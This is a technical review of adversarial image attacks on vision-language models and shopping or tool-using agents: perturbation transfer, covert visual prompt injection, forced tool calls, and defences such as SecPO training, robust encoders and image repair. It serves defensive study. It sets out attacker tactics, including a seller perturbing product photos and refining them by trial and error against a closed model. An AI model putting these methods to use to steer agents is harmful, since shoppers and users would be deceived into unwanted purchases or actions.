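A similarity score of 0.5 is a loose threshold for success. The average score was 0.56 on GPT-5.5 and 0.64 on Claude Opus 4.8, so the two descriptions typically shared a main subject and differed in much else. Chance doesn't explain the results, though, because the weakest earlier attack in the comparison succeeded only 0.1% of the time on average under the same rule. Success rates were also higher in the smaller tests. The same attack averaged 85.5% on 100 pairs and 75.0% on the full set of 1,000, and its ablation and defence results come from the 100-pair tests.

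With that discount in mind, simple image cleaning didn't help much. On average, 80.3% of attacks still succeeded after JPEG compression, and 60.5% after a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Even with the best defence, DISCO, a network trained to remove perturbations, 58.7% succeeded.

Shahgir and colleagues tested transfer on still newer models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They trained a network to produce perturbations directly and used its output as the starting point for the usual optimization. This raised the success rate of the strongest existing attack on those three models by 4.4 points. On six open-weight models that they treated as black boxes, 50 optimization steps from the trained starting point succeeded 63.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for 300 steps from a random one. The network's output without any optimization still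 succeeded 54.9% of the time and took about a hundredth of the computation that a comparable attack needed, so a seller with a thousand listings could perturb every photo.

These tests differ from a shopping agent's situation in ways that probably favour the attacker. The model saw only the altered photo and was asked only to describe it. Yuan and colleagues started from photos of 224 by 224 pixels, as did Jia and colleagues. A photo of that size would cover about 5% of a 1280 by 720 screenshot, and the model would have to process the rest of the page as well. Photographs are also poor substitutes for screenshots. On a page of prices and labels, much of the fine detail that Yuan and colleagues match would be lettering, so their method might lose its advantage.

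### Forcing exact words

A target photo can show a brass lamp, but it can't easily express an instruction like "transfer $500 to this account". Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried to get around this with an attack called CoTTA. They add the wanted sentence in very faint lettering at the centre of the photo, then tune the pixels to move the photo's vector toward those of two targets, the sentence as text and a picture of it in white letters on black. During the optimization, they also adjust the picture of the sentence to bring its vector closer to the text's. The lettering and the perturbation together stay within 16/255, so CoTTA is another attack between readable words and tuned pixels.

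The lettering has little effect by itself unless someone asks the model whether the image contains text. Matching the picture of the sentence matters most, since the attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 22% without it.

Ding and colleagues used two tasks with 100 images each. In one, the model had to describe a photo, and the attack tried to make it output a short recommendation, such as to search for a particular conference. In the other, the model had to answer a science question, and the attack tried to make it say that none of the options was right.

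| Closed model | Recommendation instead of a description | Fixed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 2% |

Ding and colleagues call this their "hard" criterion, but they had a language model score how similar the output was to the wanted sentence and counted anything above 0.3 as a success. On the description task, GPT-4o's outputs averaged 0.339 over all 100 images, so even if every failure scored zero, the 74 successes averaged at most about 0.46 (0.339 ÷ 0.74). Most were probably loose matches. On the science questions the average was 0.820 with 82% success, so nearly every success must have scored close to 1. The attack could make these models give an exact reply when the reply was a short stock phrase that fits any multiple-choice question.

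Chen and colleagues set a much harder test, with the same exact tool calls and protected details as their readable-text test. They tried three attacks built on open models.

One, called ARE, is the attack that Wu, Shah and colleagues developed for VisualWebArena-Adv. It tunes the image on four CLIP encoders, moving the image's vector toward a text that pairs the user's question with the attacker's string and away from a text that pairs the question with the true answer. Chen and colleagues removed the perturbation budget, so the optimizer could change the image by any amount. ARE still had a 0% success rate on all six models for both goals.

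They also ran CoTTA, which never produced the tool call on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, produced it 10% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and extracted the private detail at most 1% of the time on any model.

ARE and CoTTA work only at the low fixed resolution that CLIP accepts, which might explain why they failed on document pages. Chen and colleagues therefore built a third attack, TransferEns, that doesn't have this limit. It tunes the image on three complete open-weight models (Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-4B) to directly raise the probability that they answer the user's question with the exact target string, and it can change the pixels by any amount. It also scored 0% on every model tested, even Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B, which are larger models from the same families as two of those it was tuned on.

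Jia and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both tested GPT-5.5. It described the wrong subject in 69.6% of Jia and colleagues' attempts, which limited pixel changes to 16/255. It never made the tool call that Chen and colleagues were trying to trigger, even though two of their attacks had no limit on pixel changes. Chen and colleagues didn't try Jia and colleagues' method, so part of the gap may come from the method, but most of it probably comes from the difference between causing a wrong description and causing a tool call.

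Longer replies are harder to transfer because every token has to be right. Suppose a tuned image gives each token of the wanted reply an 80% chance of appearing after the ones before it. The model then produces a full three-token reply about 51% of the time (0.8³) and a full twenty-token tool call about 1.2% of the time (0.8²⁰). On the surrogate, the optimizer can push each token close to certainty. Chen and colleagues suggest that small differences in how another model splits text into tokens, formats a conversation or follows instructions are enough to make its output depart from the target string.

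CoTTA's numbers differ between the two papers because Chen and colleagues used newer models, document pages instead of photographs, longer targets and exact matching. These experiments don't show how much each change contributed. But Wu, Shah and colleagues' method, which Ding and colleagues call Agent-Attack, also did badly in Ding and colleagues' tests, scoring 3% on GPT-4o and 7% on GPT-5 in the description task. That makes it less likely that Chen and colleagues' zeros come from a faulty reimplementation.

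### Faint words against transferred pixels

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, compared readable injected text with transferred perturbations under the same limit on pixel changes. The target was LLaVA-Next-72B, an open-weight model so large that running gradients through it took a lot of compute. The model had to identify the breed in 500 photos of cats and dogs from four options, and it got 91.0% right without an attack. The attacker tried to make it choose one particular wrong breed.

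For the text attack, Zhu's program wrote an instruction to name the wrong breed in the smoothest area of each photo by shifting pixels there by exactly ε. One transfer attack tuned the photo on a 7B LLaVA model to raise the probability of the wrong answer. The other moved the photo's vector toward the average vector of all pictures of the wrong breed. The table gives the best result for each approach.

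| Perturbation budget | Faint text | Perturbation tuned on the 7B model | Perturbation matched to the breed's average vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.6% | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 16/255 | 65.4% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| 32/255 | 76.6% | 9.4% | 12.6% |

The transfer attacks failed even though the 7B and 72B models share a vision encoder, which should have made transfer easier. Zhu notes that most earlier successes used images of about 224 by 224 pixels, while these photos were 672 by 672 and went through an extra preprocessing step. The comparison favors text in one respect, since Zhu tried five letter sizes and several numbers of repetitions and reported the best result. The transfer attacks were also simple by 2026 standards, each using one surrogate and no patch matching or altered copies. Only large models followed the injected text. In a preliminary test with clearly visible words, the smaller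 open models could read the instruction but didn't follow it.

### Transfer between relatives and strangers

WebMirage's photos reliably controlled clicks on the models they were tuned on. To measure transfer, Han and colleagues tuned each photo on one open-weight model and tested it unchanged on others.

| Tuned on | Tested on | Attack success | Fall in loss on the wanted command |
|---|---|---|---|
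| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5% | 90.1% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3% | 88.6% |
| Phi-3-Vision | Phi-3.5-Vision | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | 82.0% | 78.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% | 65.7% |
| Phi-3-Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | 15% | 42.7% |
| Phi-3-Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | 4.5% | 31.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% | 46.3% |

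The upper six rows pair a model with a newer version or close variant that largely shares its vision encoder and preprocessing, and success rates there were 81.2% to 93.5%. The lower four rows pair models from different families, and success rates fell to between 4.5% and 23.8%.

The perturbations still affected unrelated models. The loss on the command that clicks the attacker's listing fell in every row, which means the command became more likely. Photos perturbed using Phi-3-Vision cut LLaVA-1.6's loss from 1.275 to 0.733. If that is an average per token, the typical probability of a wanted token rose from about 28% to 48%. But an agent acts on the text its model writes, and the model can easily choose another token over one at 48%. When photos perturbed using MiniCPM-o were given to MiniCPM-V 2.5, the loss fell from 1.253 to 0.113, or about 89% per token, and the agent usually clicked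 the listing.

Only the final loss matters for whether the agent clicks, so the size of the drop can mislead. OpenFlamingo's loss dropped by 70.0%, more than ShareGPT4V's, but its success rate was less than a third as high. Its final loss was 0.392, compared with 0.184 for ShareGPT4V.

The upper rows agree with Seip and Hein's results on fine-tuned models. The lower rows are the better guide for an agent built on GPT or Claude, because those models have no public relatives of this kind, but Han and colleagues did not test any closed models.

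### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a general reason why images might fail to transfer. They wanted to explain two 2024 studies, by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Rando and colleagues, which found that image jailbreaks didn't transfer between vision-language models. This was puzzling because adversarial images had transferred between classifiers for a decade, and text jailbreaks transferred between language models. Tuning on eight models at once hadn't helped. Those results concern older models and users who attack their own chatbot, and newer work on descriptions contradicts any general claim that images don't transfer. The explanation is still useful because it suggests what an attack needs in order to transfer.

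Suppose a network turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers and computes its output as a weighted sum of them, f(x) = w · φ(x). If a second network uses the rotated vectors Q⁻¹φ(x) and the rotated weights Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation matrix, the two networks give the same output for every input because the rotations cancel.

The two networks compute the same function, so an attacker who changes the input from x to x + δ gets the same result on both. Gupta and colleagues call this kind of input change a data-space attack, and here it transfers perfectly.

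If the attacker instead adds a vector d directly to the first network's internal vector, the output changes by w · d. Adding the same d inside the second network changes the output by (Qᵀw) · d, which equals w · (Qd). The two changes match only if the rotation Q leaves the component of d along w unchanged. In two dimensions, with w = (1, 0) and d = (0.5, 0), the first network's output rises by 0.5. If the second network's vectors are rotated by 90 degrees, its output doesn't change. If they are rotated by 180 degrees, its output falls by 0.5.

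The most effective d of a given length points along w. The transfer ratio R, the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation, R is positive half the time and negative half the time, so its average is exactly zero. Its typical size is

average of |R| ≈ √(2 ÷ (πH))

Many language models use vectors with 4,096 numbers. With H = 4,096, the formula gives √(2 ÷ 12,868) ≈ 0.012, so the effect on the second network is typically about 1.2% as large as on the first and equally likely to go in either direction. The bound that Gupta and colleagues prove puts the chance of |R| reaching 0.1 at under three in a billion.

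Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a vision-language model like the added vector d. Text is the language model's native input, but an image must first pass through an encoder and an adapter, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into ones the language model can use. Each vision-language model has its own separately trained adapter.

Several experiments fit this. In one, strings of internal vectors tuned to jailbreak one language model mostly did nothing to other models with vectors of the same length. The strings transferred consistently when the experiment was repeated with 13 fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, whose internal vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with under 0.05 for independently developed models. No pair of the vision-language models tested had similar vectors just after the adapter. The attack did transfer when the encoder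 and adapter were skipped and the vectors that enter the language part were tuned using the language model alone.

### Pixels are a shared input

The other half of the same proof implies that rotation by itself can't explain why a tuned photo fails to transfer. The lamp seller changes pixels rather than adding a vector inside a network, and every model receives the same pixels. If two vision-language models computed the same function of images, the photo would work equally well on both, however differently they rotated their vectors. So if it works on one and fails on the other, they must compute different functions.

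The recipe for attacking closed models also doesn't depend on how an encoder rotates its vectors. It compares two pictures inside one encoder by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between their vectors, and rotating both vectors doesn't change that angle. If an unseen encoder is a rotated copy of a known one, a photo that matches the brass lamp in the known encoder matches it equally well in the unseen one. The attack needs encoders to represent the same pictures as similar, but they can use different coordinates.

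Encoders do seem to largely agree on that. Jia and colleagues' photos, tuned on five open models, steered the descriptions of all eleven closed models they tried. Yuan and colleagues tuned only on versions of CLIP and still beat earlier attacks on five of six open models, whose encoders included two other designs, AIMv2 and SigLIP. Han and colleagues' loss figures also suggest this. If unrelated models were as independent as random rotations, a photo would make the wanted command less likely as often as more likely, and only slightly. In all four cross-family tests, the command became more likely, and the loss fell by 31.6% to 70.0%. Four tests are few, and a fall in loss isn't the same quantity as R, but shifts this large are hard to reconcile with a typical ratio of 0.012.

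Jia and colleagues also argue mathematically that matching patches helps an attack transfer. Their argument adds little here because it assumes that improving a correct match in the open encoder also helps the attack on the closed model, which is close to the claim in dispute.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than random rotations, and they studied only models with adapters. Their results and the newer ones are compatible if different goals rely on different parts of the model. Changing what a closed model recognizes in a photo depends on the closed model's encoder grouping images roughly as open encoders do, which training on similar image collections probably encourages. Forcing a tool call or overriding a refusal depends on producing unusual internal vectors that one particular adapter and language model respond to in a specific way, so there is much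 less reason to expect these attacks to transfer.

Gupta and colleagues also raise the possibility that transfer will get easier. Some researchers argue that models' internal representations become more alike as models grow. The results on closed models don't show easier transfer yet. The same attack had rates of 55.7% to 61.4% on the three GPT-5.6 models, compared with 69.6% on GPT-5.5.

### Would a single click transfer better?

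For transfer between models, a shopping agent falls somewhere between a model describing a photo and one writing a tool call. The seller needs only one click, which takes a command of a few tokens, such as "click 3". By the earlier calculation, a command that short should work despite small differences between models far more often than a twenty-token string.

The seller may not have to force the command. If a closed model mistakes the plain lamp for the brass one the shopper described, the agent will choose it as a match and write the click itself, with the right label and format. A forced tool call, by contrast, fails if even one argument is misspelled.

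The available tests are less encouraging. Han and colleagues measured cross-family rates of 4.5% to 23.8% for this kind of click. Those rates are higher than the 0% for long strings, though the models and tasks were different. Seip and Hein's attention-drawing photos, which also aimed to influence a choice among products, had almost no effect on closed models. Neither group used the method that works on descriptions. Han and colleagues tuned on one model at a time toward particular words, and Seip and Hein tuned for attention.

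Jia and colleagues asked their closed models only to describe images. A more informative experiment would put one of their perturbed photos in a grid of twelve lamps, ask an agent running on a current closed model to find a brass lamp, and compare its clicks with those for the unaltered photo. Until someone reports such a test, the high description rates are a reason to take the risk seriously but a poor estimate of its size.

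Even a low success rate could be profitable, because the seller reaches many shoppers. If the agent would otherwise pick among the twelve lamps at random, the seller would get 8.3% of the sales. A photo that guarantees the sale on one visit in ten and has no effect on the rest would raise that to 17.5%.

Before uploading, the seller can also send transferred images to the closed model and improve them by trial and error without gradients, as an earlier attack called AttackVLM did. Testing many images and keeping one that works might be enough. If each tuned photo had an independent 5% chance of working reliably on the shopper's agent, a seller who tried fifty on their own subscription would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one that did.

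## Does training against readable injections also stop optimized pixels?

Suppose the company behind the shopper's agent has trained its model to ignore commands printed in product photos. The lamp seller's "choose this lamp" stops working, so the seller switches to a photo with optimized pixels. If the training also weakens this attack, developers can focus mostly on one defence. Otherwise, they need a second one, which may make the agent worse at reading pages.

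Semantic training means fine-tuning a model on readable injections so that it treats instructions in untrusted content as data. It can carry over very well from typed commands to printed ones. The evidence on optimized pixels is indirect, and most of it suggests partial protection at best.

### How SecPO trains a model to disregard injections

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one method of semantic training in detail. The application puts all untrusted content, such as a web page or a seller's listing, in a separately labeled part of the model's input. Training then teaches the model to take instructions only from the user's part.

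Each training example starts from an ordinary request with data attached, such as a request for a program that finds prime numbers, with the range supplied as data. Chen and colleagues insert an unrelated instruction into the data, in this case to make an anagram of a word. The good reply is the original model's response without the injection, and the bad reply is its response when asked for the anagram directly. They built 19,157 such examples.

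Let G be a model's preference for the good reply over the bad one on a given input, so that G = log P(good reply) − log P(bad reply). The loss compares the model in training with a fixed reference model:

loss = −log σ(β × (G_model − G_reference)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The constant β is 0.1, and the model in training always gets the input with the injection. The loss shrinks as that model's preference for the good reply increases relative to the reference model's.

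Meta-SecAlign, an earlier recipe, uses direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the reference is the original model given the same injected input. The original model often follows the injection, so its preference for the safe response is low or even negative, and the model in training can exceed that preference without becoming safe. SecPO instead gives the original model the clean input. The reference then behaves as an ideal model would, as if the injection were absent, without anyone having to build that model.

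In an invented example, the original model prefers the bad reply by 20 on the injected input and the good reply by 30 on the clean one, and the partly trained model now prefers the good reply by 20. DPO compares 20 with −20, which gives 0.1 × 40 = 4 and a loss of 0.018. SecPO compares 20 with 30, which gives 0.1 × (−10) = −1 and a loss of 1.31. The update that an example causes is proportional to σ of the negated score, which is 0.018 for DPO and 0.73 for SecPO. DPO therefore changes the model very little on this example, while SecPO's update is about 40 times as large.

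Chen and colleagues also changed the attacks in the training data. Meta-SecAlign trains on fixed templates, which a determined attacker easily improves on. In the new method, a language model proposes eight wordings of each injection, the model in training responds to them, and another language model scores the responses. The next round starts from the best wording. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the best wording found. This took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips for Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues then reused the saved wordings to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B in 7 hours on 8 chips.

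They tested the result with three kinds of attack not used in training: an evolutionary search and a tree search, each with up to 800 attempts per case, and an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, with 10 attempts. The table shows success rates on Qwen3.6-27B.

| Attack | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | Searched attacks, DPO loss | Searched attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
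| Evolutionary search | 100.0% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Tree search | 100.0% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Trained attacker | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The new loss and the searched attacks each account for a large part of the gain. On 80 of AgentDojo's simulated tool-using tasks, the evolutionary search succeeded 8.8% of the time against the fully trained model, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 11.3% against GPT-5.5. The model's average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following barely changed, from 88.9% to 89.1%.

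### From typed commands to printed ones

All of that training used text. Chen and colleagues then tested the same models with Repeat-After-Me, an attack that prints the start of the reply the attacker wants on an image, with up to 1,600 attempts per case.

| Attacker's goal | Original Qwen3.6-27B | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal private data | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Make a tool call | 96% | 77% | 0% |
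| Hijack the OpenClaw agent | 80% | 92% | 0% |

After training, the model still answered 95.2% of questions about unaltered pages correctly, compared with 96.0% before. Balakrishnan and colleagues' measurements suggest that a printed word and the same word typed produce similar vectors inside the model, which could plausibly explain why a rule learned on one applies to the other. Training on text isn't sufficient by itself, however. Meta-SecAlign had also learned to ignore typed injections, but only weak ones, and a search for more effective wordings defeated it in both text and images.

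If Chen and colleagues used the same 100 document tasks as the original study, their 0% result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The result also covers only one model and one attack. But a fall from 96% to 0% is much too large for chance, and it removes the main worry about the rendering experiments, in which models had learned to follow typed and printed instructions to very different degrees.

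Results for smaller models were less clear. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, trained two versions of Qwen3-VL to put the developer's instructions above the user's. In each of their 7,192 examples, the developer sets a simple rule, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and the user's request either fits the rule or breaks it. A program checks the reply and rewards the model for following the right instruction. One training set gives the user's requests as text, another gives the same requests as images of black lettering, and a third set of the same size takes half its examples from each.

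Their three tests each presented harmful requests in a different form. The first, FigStep, prints the request in an image. In the second, the model has to combine an image with text to recover the request, and in the third it also has to undo mirror writing. The table shows how often each model complied fully. Every model also had a safety prompt.

| Model and training | Printed request | Split between image and text | Split and mirrored |
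|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompt only | 13.8% | 27.0% | 21.6% |
| Text examples | 9.8% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| Image examples | 8.5% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| Mixed examples | 0.0% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompt only | 0.0% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| Text examples | 0.0% | 5.4% | 17.6% |
| Image examples | 0.0% | 4.2% | 19.3% |
| Mixed examples | 0.0% | 4.4% | 15.3% |

Text training alone brought most of the improvement on the split requests. On mirrored requests, the 4B model complied more often after text training than with the prompt alone. The 8B model's mirrored results are harder to interpret because Sansoterra and colleagues left out cases in which the model couldn't decode the picture. That model failed to decode 22.8% of mirrored requests with only the prompt, compared with 3.4 to 4.8% after training, so training may have exposed it to requests it previously couldn't read.

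To learn resistance, the model needed examples in which it had to overrule the image, not just pictures of text. When Sansoterra and colleagues trained the 4B model only on images whose request agreed with the developer's rule, it still complied with 22.6% of the split requests, compared with 5.4% after training on the mixed set. Text training lowered the 8B model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 6.5 points, while the mixed set lowered it by 3.5 and image training did not lower it.

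These are jailbreaks, so they only partly resemble the lamp seller's attack. In SafeArena, a set of web tasks that includes harmful ones, the 8B model completed 23.2% of harmful tasks with the prompt alone, 20.0% after text training and 18.0% after mixed training. The automated judge for the jailbreak tests agreed with human labels only 80% of the time, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

Together with SecPO, the results suggest that training carries over to images when the words are easy to read and is less effective when they are harder to recover. Cisco's degraded requests, which tuned pixels made readable, fall near the boundary between these cases, and a model with semantic training would probably refuse more of them than GPT-4o did.

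Sansoterra and colleagues list no tests that use an optimized perturbation. Their attack images contain rendered text, photographs or memes, and the web tasks use ordinary pages.

### What the white-box tests in SecPO cover

SecPO doesn't include a test on optimized images either, and its white-box experiments use text. Chen and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B. GCG uses a model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model likely to give the attacker's chosen reply. With searched attacks in the training data, GCG succeeded 8.7% of the time against the DPO version and 5.8% against the SecPO version. Another white-box attack, which uses the model's embedding weights to imitate the markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.6%.

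These low rates are encouraging, since a GCG string can look like nonsense and still work as an instruction, but they are weak evidence about pixels. A text attacker has to choose each token from a fixed vocabulary, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which swap will help. An image attacker can follow the gradient directly, adjusting hundreds of thousands of numbers by tiny amounts. Chen and colleagues write that finding injection tokens is much harder than finding adversarial images. They also couldn't have tested images on Llama-3.1-8B, because it has no vision encoder.

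In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues trained against attacks that are closer to optimized pixels. They wanted to produce training attacks with less computation, so they added ten adjustable vectors to each injection and tuned the vectors directly, without requiring them to correspond to any words. An image also reaches the language part of a model as vectors that no typed text would produce. Training against these attacks protected no better against ordinary typed injections than plain text training did. Fixed injections succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after plain text training, and in the worst configuration the score on a knowledge test fell from 46.7% to 25.9%.

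This is a small hint that protection doesn't automatically carry over from tuned vectors to readable text. The experiment used an 8B model, the older loss and only ten vectors. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models resisted tuned vectors, a test that would have been more informative about images.

### When a photo stands in for an instruction

Semantic training plausibly helps against some tuned photos. SecPO trains the model to reply to an injected input as it would to the clean one. If a perturbation produces roughly the same internal state as an instruction, as the soft prompts in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* seem to, a model trained not to follow instructions in untrusted content might disregard it too. Semantic training should also weaken combined attacks. CrossInject needed a planted written instruction as well as its tuned photo, and semantic training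 directly targets such instructions.

However, a white-box attacker tunes the photo on the model after this training. The optimizer looks for any pixel change that makes the attacker's desired reply likely, including changes that the training didn't cover. Training can make the attack harder but may not prevent it. In the earlier linear example, the attack would still succeed if semantic training raised the honest lamp's lead from 2 to 10, because the large image could shift the agent's score by 15.7.

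The higher lead would matter for small pictures. Under the same assumptions, a lead of 2 holds against a colour image of up to about 206 by 206 pixels, and a lead of 10 against one of up to about 460 by 460. A seller with a thumbnail might then fail where an advertiser with a large banner would succeed. These figures are not estimates for real networks, but they show why training against readable injections may stop optimized pixels from some attackers and not others.

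Forced strings are harder to train against. SecPO makes a bad reply less likely when an instruction asks for it. But the agent has to reply "click 3" whenever the third listing suits the shopper best, so training can't simply suppress that reply. The photo also contains no instruction that would mark the click as suspicious.

When a perturbation changes what the agent perceives, the model has no injected instruction to refuse. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check the rating of the shoes bought that day and, if it is below 4.0, to buy another pair for no more than $100. The trained model finds a rating of 3.2 in the shop's data, searches for a replacement and buys a pair rated 4.4 for $80.49. As Chen and colleagues argue, this shows that the training hasn't made the model useless, but the agent can do the task only by believing untrusted data. If the shop's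 page were an image and a perturbation made 3.2 look like 4.2, the same model would correctly follow the user's instructions and not buy a replacement.

Chen and colleagues expect text attackers to move in this direction too. An attacker could post a false bug report that leads an agent to conclude it needs the attacker's software package, rather than giving the agent a command. In a large benchmark of agent tasks, 140 attacks still succeeded against their model. The agent also completed the user's task in 75 of these, and many of the injections presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the job.

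Two results from outside semantic training support the pessimistic view. WAInjectBench's detectors failed on attacks without an explicit instruction, but this is only an analogy, because a detector sorts inputs while training changes how the agent responds. Seip and Hein's system prompt, which barely weakened their attention-drawing photos, is a closer parallel. A prompt is a much weaker measure than training, but this one stated the same rule that the training teaches, and the photos contained little that the rule applied to.

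### Training the encoder on altered pixels

The alternative is a robust encoder, a vision encoder trained on optimized perturbations so that small pixel changes change its output less. Researchers usually start from CLIP. FARE trains a copy of CLIP to give an altered photo the same vector that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one. TeCoA trains the encoder to keep matching an altered photo to the written name of its subject. Robust-LLaVA builds a vision-language model around encoders that had large-scale training of this kind.

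*Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) introduces a variant called Sim-CLIP+. For each training photo, an optimizer first makes a copy whose pixel values differ from the original by at most 4/255. Training then adjusts the encoder to maximize the cosine similarity between its vectors for the photo and the copy. An encoder that gave every picture the same vector would meet this goal perfectly but be useless. To prevent this, each training step holds one vector constant while moving the other towards it, then swaps their roles.

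Sim-CLIP+ and FARE were put into two old LLaVA models without retraining the rest of either model, and the resulting models were attacked with jailbreak images. ImgJP uses only a pixel perturbation. HADES combines printed harmful words, a generated picture and a perturbation.

| Attack and model | Original CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, LLaVA with Llama-2-13B | 28.0% | 18.3% | 15.0% |
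| ImgJP, LLaVA with Vicuna-7B | 34.0% | 24.0% | 19.3% |
| HADES (violence), Llama-2-13B | 84.0% | 74.5% | 64.1% |
| HADES (violence), Vicuna-7B | 96.0% | 77.0% | 72.3% |
| HADES (toxic content), Llama-2-13B | 82.0% | 76.3% | 73.3% |
| HADES (toxic content), Vicuna-7B | 92.0% | 74.3% | 74.0% |

Sim-CLIP+ prevented almost half of ImgJP's successes but only 11 to 25% of HADES's. That fits the idea that robust encoders do little to stop readable text, although Hossain and Imteaj didn't test the printed words separately from the perturbation. The images for both attacks came from another model, MiniGPT-4, so the table measures resistance to transferred attacks. An attacker who optimized the image through the robust encoder itself would presumably succeed more often.

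The training goal of robust encoders also suggests that they will help little against printed words. These encoders learn to give similar vectors to pictures that differ by tiny amounts at each pixel. Adding a large printed command changes a photo much more than that, and a useful encoder should register the difference. FARE is also trained to preserve CLIP's response to unaltered pictures, including its tendency to classify an apple labeled "iPod" as an iPod.

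Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured that habit in *SCAM*, using 1,162 photos of objects beside a sticky note with a misleading handwritten word. The word cut the accuracy of a 7B LLaVA model from 97.5% to 58.4%, a 34B version from 99.0% to 84.9%, and GPT-4o from 99.5% to 96.8%. LLaVA's weakness seems to come from its encoder, but swapping in an encoder that misleading words fooled less often, with the same language model and training, brought no clear gain in resistance and lowered overall performance. Larger language models helped more. The notes mislabel objects and don't give orders, so they test only part of what a readable injection does, but the result suggests that changing the encoder is not a promising defense against misleading text.

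The loss of accuracy seems small on ordinary photos. With Sim-CLIP+, one LLaVA model's caption score rose from 121.9 to 122.3 and the other's fell from 118.9 to 115.3, and both answered slightly more questions correctly. Robust-CLIP also reduced accuracy only a little in Qian and Kang's phone-agent test. Neither result is strong evidence about how well the models read text. Pale grey text differs only slightly from a white page, and an encoder that has learned to disregard small pixel differences may lose it. That would block the faint text that some attackers hide in photos, but the agent could also miss the small print about a delivery charge. The two LLaVA tests covered captions and general questions about pictures, so they don't show whether this happens.

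At larger perturbation budgets, attacks on robust encoders also look more like their target. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tuned photos towards a target subject through six encoders and measured how much more strongly an independent image classifier then favoured that subject. For comparison, blending each photo half and half with a real picture of the target scored about 5.4. At 4/255, the tuned photos scored between 0.08 and 0.39 with every encoder. At 16/255, photos tuned through FARE scored 1.8 points higher than those tuned through plain CLIP, and photos tuned through TeCoA scored 2.6 points higher. The highest score was 5.2, for TeCoA at the very large budget of 64/255.

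This helps defenders, because an attacker who has to fool a robust encoder must put some real evidence of the target into the picture, which a reviewer or a second model is more likely to notice. Yang and Zhou didn't test whether people notice it. The same property may also help attackers who lack access to the target model. Photos that carry real evidence of a brass lamp should mislead more models, so a robust encoder may make a better surrogate than an ordinary one.

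In the linear example, the two kinds of training could complement each other. Semantic training might raise the decision margin, while a robust encoder lowers m, the average weight on each pixel value. If semantic training raised the margin from 2 to 10 and the encoder cut m to a fifth, the shift would fall from 15.7 to 3.1. With these made-up numbers, neither change would stop the attack alone, because 15.7 exceeds 10 and 3.1 exceeds 2, but the two together would, because 3.1 is less than 10.

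### Repairing the image while the agent runs

Developers can also leave the model's weights unchanged and repair each incoming image. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that an attack using an optimized photo often depends on a small part of the image. They blanked out a sliding window of the image vectors passed to the model's language component. Most positions made no difference, but blanking certain narrow stretches stopped the attack. Their defence, gradient-guided token masking (GTM), computes how strongly each of an incoming image's vectors influences the model's internal state just before the first word of the reply, then blanks out the most influential ones.

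They don't measure the influence on the probability of the first word, the more obvious choice, because an attacker's reply and an honest one may both begin with a word like "I". That probability would then be almost useless for measuring the attack.

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) object in *AVERT* that masking also removes details the user needs. In their system, the model first answers normally. AVERT then compares the model's internal values for the image with averages from clean images and finds the directions in which the image deviates most. The researchers ran a test on attacked photos for which they had the originals. Removing a single direction that the attack had added across the whole image stopped 90% of one kind of attack and 54% of another, while removing a random direction stopped 8%.

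AVERT removes the suspicious directions only if the answer seems to depend on them. One check measures how much less likely the answer becomes without them. Another replaces the user's question with unrelated ones, such as an addition problem, and tests whether the answer stays likely. Suppose the opening words of an answer have an average log-probability of −0.1 under the shopper's question. If an unrelated question lowers it to −8, the answer depended on the question and passes this check. If it falls only to −0.2, the answer probably came from the picture regardless of the question, and the model writes a new answer with the directions removed.

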